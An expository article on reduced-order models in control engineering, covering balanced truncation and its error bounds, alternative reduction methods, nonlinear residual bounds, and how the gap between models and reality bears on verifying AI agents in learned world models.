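# Simplified models in control engineering and in the verification of AI agents

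## Full models, reduced models and what verification asks of them

Control engineering is the work of making machines and processes behave as their users want, such as holding a room at a set temperature or cooling hot steel without warping it. Control engineers do much of this work on a mathematical model of the machine. A detailed model can be too large to analyse, so they often replace it with a much smaller one. They then need to know whether a conclusion reached on the small model still holds for the large one and for the machine itself. They have studied this question for decades and have proven answers for some kinds of model. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they test AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions, inside models of the world that also leave things out.

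### A house in four numbers

Engineers call the physical system they want to control the plant. The plant can be a house, which *House Thermal Model Estimation* (Shankar, Gaikwad and Dubey, 2025) describes by four temperatures: those of the indoor air, the walls, the attic and the mass inside the house, such as furniture. These four temperatures make up the state. Anyone who knows the current state and everything that will act on the house from now on can work out all later temperatures without knowing more about the past. The input is what the controller can set, here the heat that the heating or cooling system adds or removes. The output is what somebody measures or cares about, here the indoor air temperature, which is the only one of the four that the occupants can measure. Disturbances, such as weather, sunshine and warm appliances, also act on the house, but the controller cannot set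 them.

Heat flows from warm to cold, and faster when the difference is larger. Each temperature therefore changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the temperatures and the inputs, and (leaving the disturbances aside, or counting them among the inputs) the whole model fits into two lines:

x' = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of state variables, x' the list of their rates of change, u the input and y the output. A, B and C are tables of constants, or matrices. An even simpler house shows what they contain. Keep only the air temperature x₁ and the wall temperature x₂, and measure both as differences from a steady outdoor temperature:

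x₁' = −(a + b)x₁ + ax₂ + cu

x₂' = dx₁ − (d + e)x₂

y = x₁

The constant a sets how fast the wall warms or cools the air, and b sets how fast the air loses heat through the windows; d and e are the corresponding constants for the wall. The heater warms the air directly and the wall only through the air, so the first entry of B is c and the second is zero. C is (1, 0) because the air temperature is the only output. Engineers call a model of this form linear. If the house starts in balance with the outdoors, doubling the heating exactly doubles the rise in temperature at every moment. Many plants are not linear, and the theory is harder for them.

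Shankar and colleagues treat their four-state model as the truth and fit a two-state and a one-state model to it. The detailed reference model is called the full-order model. The other two are called reduced-order models, and they should give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs with fewer state variables. Even the full-order model is a rough description of a house, since it uses only four temperatures.

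### Where thousands of states come from

A model needs more states when a quantity varies through space. The temperature inside a steel rail differs from point to point, so engineers lay a mesh over the cross-section and track one temperature at each node. MOR Wiki's *Steel Profile*, a standard test problem about cooling rails in a rolling mill, models the same rail at four levels of detail, with 1,357, 5,177, 20,209 and 79,841 states. Each refinement halves the mesh spacing, which roughly quadruples the number of states and at best cuts the error due to the mesh to a quarter. All four versions have only seven inputs and six outputs.

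If tens of thousands of internal temperatures matter only through six outputs, a far smaller model might do nearly as well. Engineers have standard ways to look for one, such as balanced truncation, which discards the internal directions that contribute least to how the inputs affect the outputs.

The other motive is to reduce the computation that checking requires. If an engineer knows each state variable only to within an interval, the possible starting states fill a box with 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of state variables. That makes 16 corners for the four-state house and more than a trillion for a model with 40 states. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, use this count to explain why an earlier method, which ran a simulation from every corner, becomes infeasible for large models. A grid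 of starting points is even larger. With ten values per state variable, it has ten thousand points for the house and 10¹³⁵⁷ for the coarsest rail model. Computer scientists call this exponential growth the state-space explosion.

Some large models can be checked directly. Althoff (2017), in *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs*, points out that the computation required by newer tools for linear systems grows only polynomially with the number of states. Althoff put the practical limit at about 1,000 state variables where the inputs may vary arbitrarily within bounds, and then raised it to several thousand on a model of a bridge. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2018) reports a check of a heat-diffusion model with a billion state variables, which worked because the method could exploit the problem's structure. The need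 for a reduced model therefore depends on whether the model is linear, how freely its inputs can vary, and how many quantities have to stay within limits. Althoff gives the example of a large power network, where every voltage and every frequency must stay within its bounds, so a reduced model that reproduces six outputs well is little help.

### Simulating some cases, proving all of them

Engineers ordinarily test a design on a model by simulating it. Maler (2014) explains in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that each simulation computes what follows from one starting state and one course of the input over time. An engineer might simulate the house from 19 degrees through a cold January night and see that the air never drops below 16. But there are uncountably many possible starting temperatures and nights, so even a thousand good runs leave nearly all of them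 untested.

Verification, in Maler's sense, means checking whether the plant stays out of the forbidden region for every starting state in a given set and every admissible course of the input and the disturbances. The usual tool is the reachable set, which contains every state that the system can attain under those conditions. A program computes it in short time steps. At each step, it takes the whole set of states possible at that moment and works out every state that any allowed input could lead to by the next. This takes much more computation than a single run, but if the reachable set never touches the forbidden region, no run does.

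Computers can seldom find the exact reachable set, so they compute a somewhat larger one that certainly contains it. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives a small example that covers uncountably many starting values at once. The equation is x' = x², the starting value z lies anywhere between 1 and 1.25, and time t runs from 0 to 1/8. The approximate solution is z + z²t, with a band of 1/8 on either side. Any curve inside the band can be turned into a new curve by squaring it, integrating over time and adding z. Calculating with ranges instead of single numbers shows that the new curve differs from the approximate solution by at most 21/256, or about 0.08, so it also lies inside the band. The true solution is the only curve that this operation leaves unchanged, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it lies in the band for every z in the range.

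Therefore, x stays below 1.58, which proves the system safe if the limit is 1.6. This equation happens to have an exact solution, z/(1 − zt), whose largest value here is about 1.48, so the system is also safe if the limit is 1.5. But the check cannot prove that, because the band extends past 1.5.

A check of this kind is sound, which means that it never declares an unsafe system safe. It may still fail to clear a safe system. A check that always answered "don't know" would be sound but useless, which is why much of the effort in this field goes into making the computed sets tight. Bugs can also make an implementation of a sound method unsound. Qian and Platzer wrote a program that re-examines the output of reachability tools as a formal proof, and in the process they found soundness bugs in two implementations.

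A proof about a reduced model does not automatically hold for the full model. Tran and colleagues stress that the usual reduction methods give approximations, often on the assumption that the system starts from a zero state, and that a proof carries over only with a guaranteed bound on the error that also accounts for the starting states. For example, if the air temperature in the reduced model of a house never differs from that in the full model by more than half a degree, and the limit is 26 degrees, it is enough to prove that the reduced model stays below 25.5. In their experiments, Tran and colleagues reduced models with around a thousand states to tens of states, with errors small enough to prove or disprove the properties of interest.

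People who test self-driving cars and similar systems often do not try to prove them safe. According to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, methods that analyse the insides of a system do not scale to the large neural networks in use. Testers instead treat the system as a black box and search for runs that end in failure, which works on larger systems but gives no formal guarantee. A failure in the simulator shows that the system can fail there, but a long search that finds none is weaker evidence that the system is safe, and its strength depends on how the testers searched.

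### World models

In AI research, a world model predicts what follows from an agent's actions, and a policy is the rule by which the agent chooses them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a policy, which takes the agent's information and returns an action, from a world model, which takes a state and an action and returns possible consequences. In control engineering terms, the agent's surroundings are the plant, its actions are the plant's inputs, its observations are the plant's outputs, and the policy acts as the controller. A rollout is one run of a policy, in reality or inside a model.

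World models can be built in very different ways. Some are video predictors, which take camera images and a robot's intended movement and generate the images that should come next. Others predict a compressed internal state instead of images, which usually takes less computing, as *World Models* (2026) notes. For agents that work with text, a language model can serve as the world model by predicting what the real system would send back if the agent's proposed command were run. *False Prophets* (2026) points out the advantage that nobody has to execute the command to get the prediction. A world model can also be a program of explicit rules written by a person or an AI, such as a driving simulator or a mock web shop with a few hundred invented customers.

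The limits of a written model can be easier to state than those of a learned one. A physics-based simulator may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, as Wang and colleagues put it, whereas a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. *Model Predictive HVAC Control with Online Occupancy Model* (2014) builds a thermal model of a building down to the layers of the walls. It can state in a single line its assumptions that the air is well mixed and that the convection coefficients are constant over time, but nobody knows how to write a similar line for a network trained on video.

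It also matters who uses the model. An agent can plan with it by predicting the outcomes of several actions, taking the one that looks best, observing the result and predicting again. An outside tester can instead use it to run a finished policy through many simulated situations and count the failures. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes video models that rank robot policies and flag unsafe behaviour entirely in simulation. A planning agent gets some correction from reality at each step, but the tester gets none until the robot is running, so the test results depend on the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues add that the value of these results as evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test. For example, if the robot plans with the same video model that the tester uses, and that model makes glass doors disappear, the robot will pass the test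 even though it will walk into real glass doors.

### Two gaps

There are normally two gaps between a reduced model and the world. The first is between the reduced model and the full-order model. Both models are mathematical objects, so an engineer can calculate with the difference between them. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction with pyMOR* (Kleikamp, Mlinarić et al., 2026) gives the standard inequality for stable linear models: the difference between the two outputs is at most the size of the input times a fixed number that can be computed from the two models. This holds for every input, including untested ones.

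The other gap lies between the full-order model and reality, and no calculation on the models alone can bound it. The equations for the steel rail assume that the rail is infinitely long, so that a flat cross-section will do. Whether an actual rail in an actual mill cools that way is a question for thermometers. Balci (1998), writing about simulation in general, calls this comparison of a model with the real system validation. (What Balci calls verification is checking the accuracy of turning one form of a model into another, which is narrower than Maler's use of the word.)

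A result about the first gap can easily be misread as covering both. The house study covers only the first. Shankar and colleagues generated all their temperature data with the four-state model, using household electricity records from Austin, Texas, and weather from Gainesville, Florida, so the data do not describe a real house. This does not matter for their purpose, which was to compare small models and ways of fitting them. But their accuracy figures measure only how well models with one or two states match the four-state model, which the study did not test against a real house. They measured the first gap over four seasons and three thermostat settings but did not bound it, so even for that gap the result is simulation evidence rather than a proof.

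The reduced model's error relative to the full model adds to the full model's error relative to the real system. If a theorem guarantees that a reduced model of a house stays within half a degree of the full model, and measurements in a real house show that the full model is off by as much as two degrees, then the margin has to be two and a half degrees. A theorem with a tighter bound would barely reduce that margin.

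A learned world model often has no full-order model between it and reality. A company that trains a video predictor on recordings of kitchens, for example, has no full set of equations for kitchens that the predictor simplifies. Control engineers meet this situation as well. Kleikamp and colleagues mention plants for which only measurement data exist and no full mathematical model. The two gaps then become one, between the small model and reality, and the inequalities that compare one model with another cannot be applied. One exception is a world model trained to imitate a slow but trusted simulator. The simulator can then serve as the full-order model, and developers can at least hope to bound the first gap, as in the house study.

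When a full-order model exists, the engineer first reduces it, bounds the error, and tries to prove the safety limit on the reduced model with a margin for that error. If the proof is inconclusive, like the one with the limit of 1.5, the engineer refines the model or the bound and tries again. The engineer then closes the loop by letting a controller choose the inputs based on the outputs, often with the reduced model inside the controller. Last, the engineer compares the full-order model with measurements from the plant. Someone who checks an AI agent in a learned world model usually has no full-order model to reduce or to bound the error against, and has to get most of the assurance from comparing the learned model with measurements.

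## Reducing a linear model by balanced truncation

Balanced truncation, which Moore introduced in 1981, gives an engineer both a reduced model and a bound on its error in one calculation, provided the full-order model is linear and stable. A model is stable if every state variable decays to zero without any input, as the temperatures in an unheated house drift towards the temperature outdoors. Most of the calculation consists of ranking the model's internal directions, so that the engineer knows which to discard.

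### Why one test is not enough

A state variable matters only if the input can move it and the output responds to it. Suppose the boiler that heats the house also heats a garden shed. The boiler easily changes the shed's temperature, but if no heat gets from the shed to the house, the indoor air temperature doesn't depend on it, and the model can leave the shed out. Someone who judged variables only by how easily the input moves them would keep the shed's temperature unnecessarily. They could also make the opposite mistake and drop a variable that the input barely moves, even though small changes in it strongly affect the output.

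The lecture notes in University of Hamburg's *Model Reduction* turn both questions into numbers by way of energy, which here means the integral of a signal's square over time. The least input energy that brings the system from rest to a state x is xᵀP⁻¹x. If the system starts from x and gets no further input, the energy of its output is xᵀQx. (The raised T swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.) P is the controllability Gramian and Q the observability Gramian. Both are square matrices with one row and one column per state variable, and both follow from A, B and C through a pair of linear equations, the Lyapunov equations:

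AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0

AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0

Where P is large, a little input energy goes a long way. Where Q is large, the state shows up strongly at the output.

The same notes give a two-state model in which the two tests contradict each other. The second state variable has a free scale factor, which amounts to a choice of unit. If the unit is the metre, P and Q both have 1/2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Switching to kilometres multiplies the second entry of P by a millionth and the second entry of Q by a million. An engineer who looked only at P would now drop the second variable as almost unreachable, while one who looked only at Q would drop the first as almost invisible.

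The choice between kilometres and metres should not affect how the reduced model behaves, but the two resulting one-state models behave very differently. Under a constant input of 1, the output of the full model settles at 1. The output of the model that keeps the second variable settles at 2, and that of the model that keeps the first settles at −1, which has the wrong sign.

The product PQ avoids the problem because the scale factor cancels, so its eigenvalues are 1/4 and 1 in any unit. Their square roots, 1/2 and 1, are the Hankel singular values of the model. The second variable has the larger value, so it is the one to keep.

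### The procedure

In this example P and Q were already diagonal, so the ranking applied directly to the original state variables. Usually they aren't, and the engineer has to find new coordinates first. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Solve the two Lyapunov equations for P and Q.
2. Factor them as P = RRᵀ and Q = LLᵀ, and compute the singular value decomposition LᵀR = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors on the diagonal of Σ are the Hankel singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ.
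3. Change coordinates with the matrix T = RVΣ^(−1/2), so that A becomes T⁻¹AT, B becomes T⁻¹B and C becomes CT. Both Gramians are now equal to Σ, and engineers call the model balanced.
4. Keep the first r state variables: the upper left r-by-r block of the new A, the first r rows of the new B and the first r columns of the new C.

In balanced coordinates, the two tests agree. Bringing the i-th variable from 0 to 1, with all others at zero, takes an input energy of at least 1/σᵢ. After the input stops, the output has a total energy of σᵢ. The ratio of this output energy to the minimum input energy is σᵢ², so σᵢ is the square root of that ratio. A direction with a small σᵢ is both hard to reach with the input and hard to observe in the output.

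The new state variables are linear combinations of the old ones, so the reduced model of a house no longer has a variable for the temperature of the walls. This is harmless as long as the outputs include everything the engineer cares about.

### The bound of Enns and Glover

The error is the difference between the two models' outputs when both receive the same input. This difference is the output of another linear system, the error system, whose strength is usually measured by its H-infinity norm. For a stable system, this norm is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, where size means the square root of the energy. The error system's norm is the fixed number in the inequality that Kleikamp and colleagues give for stable linear models.

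The H-infinity norm is easier to compute using frequencies. A sine wave of frequency ω at the input of a linear system eventually produces a sine wave of the same frequency at the output, scaled by some factor. With one input and one output, that factor is the absolute value of the transfer function G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B at s = iω, and the H-infinity norm is its highest value over all frequencies. A constant input has frequency zero.

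The theorem says that if G is the full model and G_r its balanced truncation to r states, then

‖G − G_r‖ ≤ 2(σ_{r+1} + … + σₙ),

where a value that occurs several times counts only once. According to Stanford University's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001), Dale Enns first proved it in a doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1984, and Keith Glover proved it independently in Cambridge the same year. The right-hand side depends only on the Hankel singular values, so the engineer knows the bound before building any reduced model. That makes it an a priori bound.

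The theorem requires the full model to be linear, with constant matrices, and stable. Every direction of the state must also be both reachable and observable, but any that are not can be removed first without error. Finally, the cut must fall between two different values, σ_r > σ_{r+1}, in which case the reduced model is also stable. If the cut splits a group of equal values, the reduced model can be unstable, according to the Stanford lecture.

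The bound also assumes that both models start from the zero state, so it needs an extra term if the house is already warm at the start. It requires exact Gramians too, but for very large models these are only approximate. The bound limits the energy of the error over the whole run, whereas checking a safety limit of 26 degrees requires a bound on the peak error.

*Model Reduction by Balanced Truncation for Systems with Nuclear Hankel Operators* (Guiver and Opmeer, 2014) proves the same bound for systems with infinitely many states, provided that the Hankel singular values have a finite sum. One of its examples is a rod whose temperature is measured at the end where heat enters. For such a system, the theorem can bound the error of a small model relative to the heat equation itself instead of a mesh approximation of it.

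Each step of the proof removes all the state variables that share one value σ. The version in the Stanford lecture adds inputs and outputs to the error system so that the enlarged system amplifies every frequency by exactly 2σ. The error system is part of the enlarged system and cannot amplify more than the whole, so its norm is at most 2σ. The reduced model is still balanced and its remaining values are unchanged, so the same step works for the next value up. The total error is at most the sum of the errors from each step, which gives the sum in the theorem. Repeated values count once because a single step removes all the variables that share them.

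*A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations* (Glover, 1989) shows that no stable model with r states, whatever method produced it, can have an error below σ_{r+1}. Past inputs affect such a model's future output only through the r numbers in its state. Some nonzero combination of the r + 1 past inputs that belong to the r + 1 largest Hankel singular values therefore leaves the reduced model at the zero state, so its output is zero once the input stops. The full model's output after the same input is at least σ_{r+1} times the size of that input. The error of a balanced truncation therefore lies between the first discarded value and twice the sum of all the discarded ones.

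### A two-state example

Take a plant with a slow part and a fast part. One input drives both, and the output is their sum:

x₁' = −x₁ + u

x₂' = −10x₂ + u

y = x₁ + x₂

Because A is diagonal, the Lyapunov equation for P splits into a separate equation for each entry: −2P₁₁ + 1 = 0, −11P₁₂ + 1 = 0 and −20P₂₂ + 1 = 0. So P has 1/2 and 1/20 on the diagonal and 1/11 off it. Q is the same matrix, since A is symmetric and C is the transpose of B. The Hankel singular values are therefore the eigenvalues of P, which are 0.5177 and 0.0323. If the engineer keeps one state, the theorem bounds the error by twice the smaller value, or 0.0647.

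The new first variable is 0.982x₁ + 0.191x₂, so it is mostly the slow part with some of the fast part. Keeping only this variable gives a reduced model with the transfer function 1.375/(s + 1.328). When the input is held at 1, the output of the full model settles at 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 and that of the reduced model at 1.0353. The difference, 0.0647, equals the bound, so a constant input is the worst case.

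A more obvious way to simplify this plant is to delete the fast part and keep x₁. The output then settles at 1 instead of 1.1, an error of 0.1. Balanced truncation gives a smaller error with the same number of states because its one variable also reproduces some of the fast part's contribution.

### When the bound is exact

The two-state example follows a general rule. For a system with one input and one output, each Hankel singular value has a sign, +1 or −1. If all the values are distinct, the response to a constant input of 1 settles at twice the signed sum of the values, a fact used in *A new estimation of the lower error bound in balanced truncation method* by Minh, Batlle and Fossas. In the example both signs are positive, so the response settles at 2(0.5177 + 0.0323) = 1.1.

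Truncation does not change the values or signs of the remaining variables, so the error under a constant input is exactly twice the signed sum of the discarded values. If their signs all agree, no terms cancel and the error reaches the bound. *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound* (Reiter, Embree and Gugercin, 2022) proves that this condition is sufficient. It always holds when only one value is discarded.

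The test model has four states, with Hankel singular values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and signs +, +, − and −. Keeping three states gives an error of 0.02 and keeping two gives 0.22, both equal to the bound. Keeping one state discards values of both signs, and the error is 2(1 − 0.1 − 0.01) = 1.78, compared with a bound of 2(1 + 0.1 + 0.01) = 2.22.

All signs agree in many physical systems that store energy in only one way. Opmeer and Reis (2014), in *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems*, give as examples circuits of resistors and capacitors, and mechanical systems of masses and dampers without springs. The two-state house is another example. Its heater warms the air, its thermometer measures the air temperature, and the constants a and d that couple air and wall are both positive, so the signs are equal by a rule of Reiter and colleagues. For systems of this type with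 m inputs and m outputs, Opmeer and Reis show that the true error is at least the bound divided by m. With two inputs and two outputs, for example, the bound is at most twice the true error.

The signs also show that dropping the smallest values does not always give the smallest error. Minh and colleagues construct a five-state model with the values 5, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, in which only the third has a negative sign. Dropping the two smallest gives an error of 9, equal to the bound. Dropping the second and third instead gives an error of 5.64, because they partly cancel, even though the bound for that choice is 14. The model is rather artificial, since its values hardly fall off and any reduction does badly. Minh and colleagues also note that their argument does not carry over to models with several inputs and outputs. An engineer who needs a guarantee in advance still does best to drop the smallest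 values.

### Choosing the number of states

An engineer usually starts with a tolerance and wants the smallest r that meets it. If the size of the output error may be at most 0.05 for any input of size up to 10, the norm of the error system may be at most 0.005. The engineer adds up the Hankel singular values, starting with the smallest, and stops before twice the sum exceeds 0.005. The reduced model keeps the r states that correspond to the remaining values.

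The Stanford lecture applies this to a seven-state model with Hankel singular values 0.1793, 0.1789, 0.1077, 0.1076, 0.00076, 0.00008 and 0.00003. Dropping the last three states gives an upper bound of 0.0017 on the error, well within the tolerance, so four states are enough. The true error is 0.0014. Three states are too few, because the first discarded value would then be 0.1076, and no three-state model can have an error smaller than that.

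The error bound can lead an engineer to keep more states than necessary. With a tolerance of 0.22, the bound requires three states, since it is 0.217 for three and about 0.43 for two. Yet the true error of the two-state truncation is 0.2153, which is also within the tolerance. If one extra state matters, an engineer should therefore also build the smaller model and compute the norm of its error directly, at least when the full model is small enough for that. The pyMOR software of Kleikamp and colleagues accepts a target error in place of a number of states.

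The Hankel singular values depend on the units of the inputs and outputs, but not on those of the state variables. If one output is a temperature in degrees and another is a power in watts, the norm adds their squares, and a tolerance of 0.005 means little until the engineer has scaled each output by its acceptable error.

### Other ways to reduce a linear model

Balanced truncation is not optimal, as Glover notes, and there are alternatives. The table shows several methods applied to the two-state example, each keeping one state.

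| Method | Reduced model | Largest error | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the fast part | 1/(s + 1) | 0.1000 | constant input |
| Balanced truncation | 1.375/(s + 1.328) | 0.0647 | constant input |
| Balanced singular perturbation | 0.0647 + 1.070/(s + 1.034) | 0.0647 | very fast inputs |
| Hankel-norm approximation | 0.0323 + 1.213/(s + 1.172) | 0.0323 | every frequency |
| Moment matching at zero | 1.198/(s + 1.089) | 0.0697 | frequency of about 3.9 |

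Balanced singular perturbation uses the same coordinates as balanced truncation, but it sets the discarded variables' rates of change to zero rather than the variables themselves. This treats those variables as if they settled instantly. The error bound is the same, but the steady response to a constant input exactly matches the full model's, and the error shifts to inputs that change quickly. This suits a controller used mainly to hold a steady temperature.

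Hankel-norm approximation minimizes only the error in the output after the input has stopped, and achieves σ_{r+1}, the smallest error possible for a model of that size. With a suitable constant added to the transfer function, its H-infinity error is at most the sum of the discarded values, half the bound for balanced truncation. When only the last value is discarded, as in the table, no method can do better. But the added constant makes the output jump whenever the input jumps, which the full model's output never does. Guiver and Opmeer show that when values repeat, the standard bound for the Hankel-optimal model counts each repetition, and the model with the halved bound is generally a different one.

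Moment matching, which engineers usually carry out with Krylov methods, works from the transfer function. It builds a small model whose transfer function agrees with the full one at a few chosen frequencies or other values of s, often in its first derivatives too. In the table, the value and the slope agree at s = 0. The result is nearly as good as balanced truncation, but the method did not provide the figure of 0.0697 beforehand, and finding it required a search over all frequencies of the finished model. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation*, consider balanced truncation much sounder in theory because it comes with a fairly tight bound on the error over all frequencies.

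Engineers use Krylov methods anyway because they take little computation. Matching a model at a point only requires solving a few linear systems of equations, which is feasible for very large models when each state variable interacts with only a few others, as on a mesh. A more refined version, the iterative rational Krylov algorithm, chooses the points automatically. It builds a reduced model, derives new matching points from it, and repeats until the points stop changing. Balanced truncation, by contrast, needs the Gramians, which are full matrices even when A is almost entirely zeros. For the finest of the steel rail models, which has 79,841 states, each Gramian has more than six billion entries.

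## Bounding the error of very large and nonlinear models

Software for very large models approximates each Gramian by ZZᵀ, where Z is a tall, narrow matrix, and never writes out the Gramian itself. For the finest rail model, a Z with 200 columns has about 16 million entries, while the full Gramian has more than six billion. This approximation usually works well when a model has few inputs and outputs. But the bound of Enns and Glover no longer strictly applies when the Gramians are approximate, and it doesn't apply at all to nonlinear models. In both cases engineers need another way to certify the error, and the guarantee they get is usually weaker.

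### Approximate Gramians

In the two-state example from the last section, the Gramians P and Q are equal, with eigenvalues 0.5177 and 0.0323. If the software keeps only the eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue, balanced truncation returns the same one-state model as before, with the same error of 0.0647. But the computed Hankel singular values are now 0.5177 and 0, so the computed error bound, twice the sum of the discarded values, is zero.

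The usual solvers approximate the Gramians from below, meaning that P minus its approximation has no negative eigenvalues. Zhang and Li prove that in this case no computed Hankel singular value exceeds the true one. With 200 columns, at most 200 of the computed values for the rail model are nonzero, and the other 79,641 count as zero. The true values are probably tiny, so the formula still gives a good estimate, but it can only err on the low side and is therefore not a bound.

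Zhang and Li repair the bound by adding a term for the error in the Gramians. If that error is ε, the term shrinks only as the fourth root of ε. One square root arises because an error of ε in P can mean an error of √ε in its factor Z, and the other because the proof bounds the square of the norm. To make the term ten times smaller, an engineer therefore needs Gramians that are 10,000 times more accurate. Zhang and Li call this "pretty disappointing". The term also depends on the gap between the last Hankel singular value kept and the first one discarded, and on several constants of the exact reduction, which the engineer could not compute.

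The proof also has a flaw. It equates the H-infinity norm of a system with its largest Hankel singular value, but for 1/(s + 1) the norm is 1 and the value is 1/2. The norm is in fact at most twice the sum of all the Hankel singular values. The difference between the exact and the approximate reduced model is a system with twice as many states as either, so multiplying the extra term by four times the number of states kept makes the bound valid, though even looser than before. Checking the error at many frequencies takes less computation, with one sparse system of equations to solve for the full model at each frequency, but it can miss a narrow peak between two of them.

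### Models of masses and springs

A mechanical structure such as a bridge has equations of the form Mx″ + Ex′ + Kx = Bu, where M contains the masses, E the damping and K the stiffness. An engineer can combine the positions and velocities into one list of state variables, twice as long as the list of positions, and apply balanced truncation with its usual error bound. But the reduced model's variables mix positions with velocities, so it is generally no longer a model of masses, dampers and springs, which makes it harder to connect to models of other mechanical parts.

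Second-order balancing preserves the second-order form, for example by balancing only the blocks of the Gramians that belong to the positions. According to Kleikamp and colleagues, none of the proposed methods has a rigorous error bound like that of ordinary balanced truncation. The error system is still linear, so if it is stable and not too large, the engineer can build the reduced model first and then compute the H-infinity norm of the error. Without a bound, however, the engineer cannot choose the number of states in advance.

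### Putting the reduced solution into the full equations

A nonlinear model has no transfer function, so engineers work directly with its equations. The full model is x′ = f(x, u), and x̂ is the reduced model's solution, translated back into the full set of state variables. If x̂ were exact, x̂′ would equal f(x̂, u). The difference between the two, f(x̂, u) − x̂′, is the residual, which an engineer can calculate without knowing the true solution x. From here on, r stands for the largest size of the residual instead of a number of states.

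It remains to find out how far the residual can push x̂ away from x. This depends on whether nearby solutions of the full model move apart or together. The one-sided Lipschitz constant L measures that. It is the smallest number for which

(f(x₁, u) − f(x₂, u)) · (x₁ − x₂) ≤ L|x₁ − x₂|²

for all pairs of states in the region of interest and all allowed inputs. If L is negative, any two solutions with the same input approach each other at a relative rate of at least |L|, and the system is contracting. If L is positive, they may separate at a relative rate of up to L.

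Now let e be the distance between x and x̂. The difference x − x̂ changes at the rate

[f(x, u) − f(x̂, u)] + [f(x̂, u) − x̂′].

Take the scalar product with x − x̂. The left-hand side becomes e·e′, the first bracket contributes at most Le², and the second, which is the residual, at most re. Dividing by e gives

e′ ≤ Le + r.

If x and x̂ start from the same state, then e(t) ≤ r(exp(Lt) − 1)/L, or rt if L is zero. A starting error of e₀ adds e₀ exp(Lt) to the bound.

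We can test the formula on the equation x′ = x² from the first section. The approximate solution was z + z²t, with z between 1 and 1.25 and t up to 1/8. Its derivative is z², while the right side of the equation is (z + z²t)², so the residual is 2z³t + z⁴t², which is at most 0.53. L is the largest possible value of x₁ + x₂. Since x stays below 1.58, as shown earlier, L is at most 3.2. The formula then gives an error of at most 0.53 × (exp(0.4) − 1)/3.2, or about 0.08. The largest true error is 0.036.

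This kind of bound is called a posteriori because the engineer computes it after building the reduced model, here from one of the model's runs. It applies only to that run and its input, whereas the bound of Enns and Glover applies to every input.

Reduced-basis methods use such bounds to build the reduced model. They are meant for equations that must be solved for many parameter values, such as the cooling of a rail for different steels. The program solves the full model for one steel and takes the solution as the first basis pattern. It then runs the reduced model for a long list of other steels, computes the error bound for each, solves the full model only for the steel with the largest bound, and adds that solution to the basis. It repeats this until every bound on the list is below the tolerance. The program can later compute the bound for a steel that was not on the list, too.

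Computing the residual is slow because it requires evaluating f at full size, which is the work the reduced model was supposed to save. If f is a sum of fixed matrices with coefficients that depend on the parameters, the program can compute the necessary products beforehand, and each new residual then takes very little time. This doesn't work for a general nonlinear f. Kleikamp and colleagues describe a common remedy, empirical interpolation, which evaluates only a few entries of f and fills in the others from patterns found in earlier simulations. This makes the reduced model fast, but a residual computed with the interpolated f leaves out the interpolation error, so a rigorous bound has to account for that error separately.

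### Contraction

The sign of L matters enormously over long horizons. The table gives the error bound for a residual of 0.001 and no starting error.

| Time | L = 1 | L = 0 | L = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 22 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 485,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

A more accurate reduced model helps little when L is positive. For a tolerance of 0.1, with L = 1 and a residual of 0.001, the bound exceeds the tolerance after 4.6 time units. With a residual ten times smaller, it exceeds the tolerance after 6.9, and every further tenfold improvement adds another 2.3. With L = −1, even a crude model with a residual of 0.1 stays within the tolerance forever, so certifying a long prediction depends more on contraction than on a small error at each step.

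The growth can be real, or it can reflect only a pessimistic bound. For x′ = x − x³, L is 1 over all states. Two solutions that start at 0.0005 and −0.0005 end up near 1 and −1, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 2. But if the engineer can show that both x and x̂ stay above 0.8, the bound can use the value of L for that region, which is −0.92. The error is then at most about 1.1 times the residual, however long the run.

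L also depends on how one measures distance. In the system x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂, x₂′ = −x₂, every solution decays to zero, yet L is 4. If the engineer replaces x₂ by z = 10x₂, which gives differences in the second variable ten times the weight, L drops to −0.5. So a system can be contracting even if L is positive in the original coordinates, and finding better coordinates can be a large part of the work.

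Le Coënt and Fribourg (2019), in *Guaranteed optimal reachability control of reaction-diffusion equations using one-sided Lipschitz constants*, apply this to a substance that reacts while it spreads along a rod. A controller sets the concentrations at the two ends and may change them at regular intervals. Earlier error estimates for similar planning methods contain a constant that grows exponentially with the horizon. Le Coënt and Fribourg bound the error after k intervals by (2k + 1)ε, where ε is the largest distance between a state and the nearest point of the planner's grid. Their bound requires a negative L and short enough time steps.

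They also prove that L is negative whenever diffusion is strong enough. On a rod of length 1, diffusion lowers L by about ten times the diffusion coefficient. If the reaction alone has L = 1 and the coefficient is 0.2, L for the whole system is about −1 or less. The ordinary Lipschitz constant, which doesn't distinguish solutions that move apart from solutions that move together, is useless here because it is around 8,000 with a mesh of 100 intervals and grows as the mesh gets finer.

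### Balancing nonlinear models

A residual bound covers one run at a time, so researchers have also tried to extend balancing to nonlinear models, hoping for a bound that covers all inputs. The obvious extension keeps the input and output energies that the Gramians measure. For a nonlinear model, these energies are not quadratic functions of the state. Computing them requires solving partial differential equations with as many variables as the model has states, and the resulting reduced models generally have no rigorous error bound.

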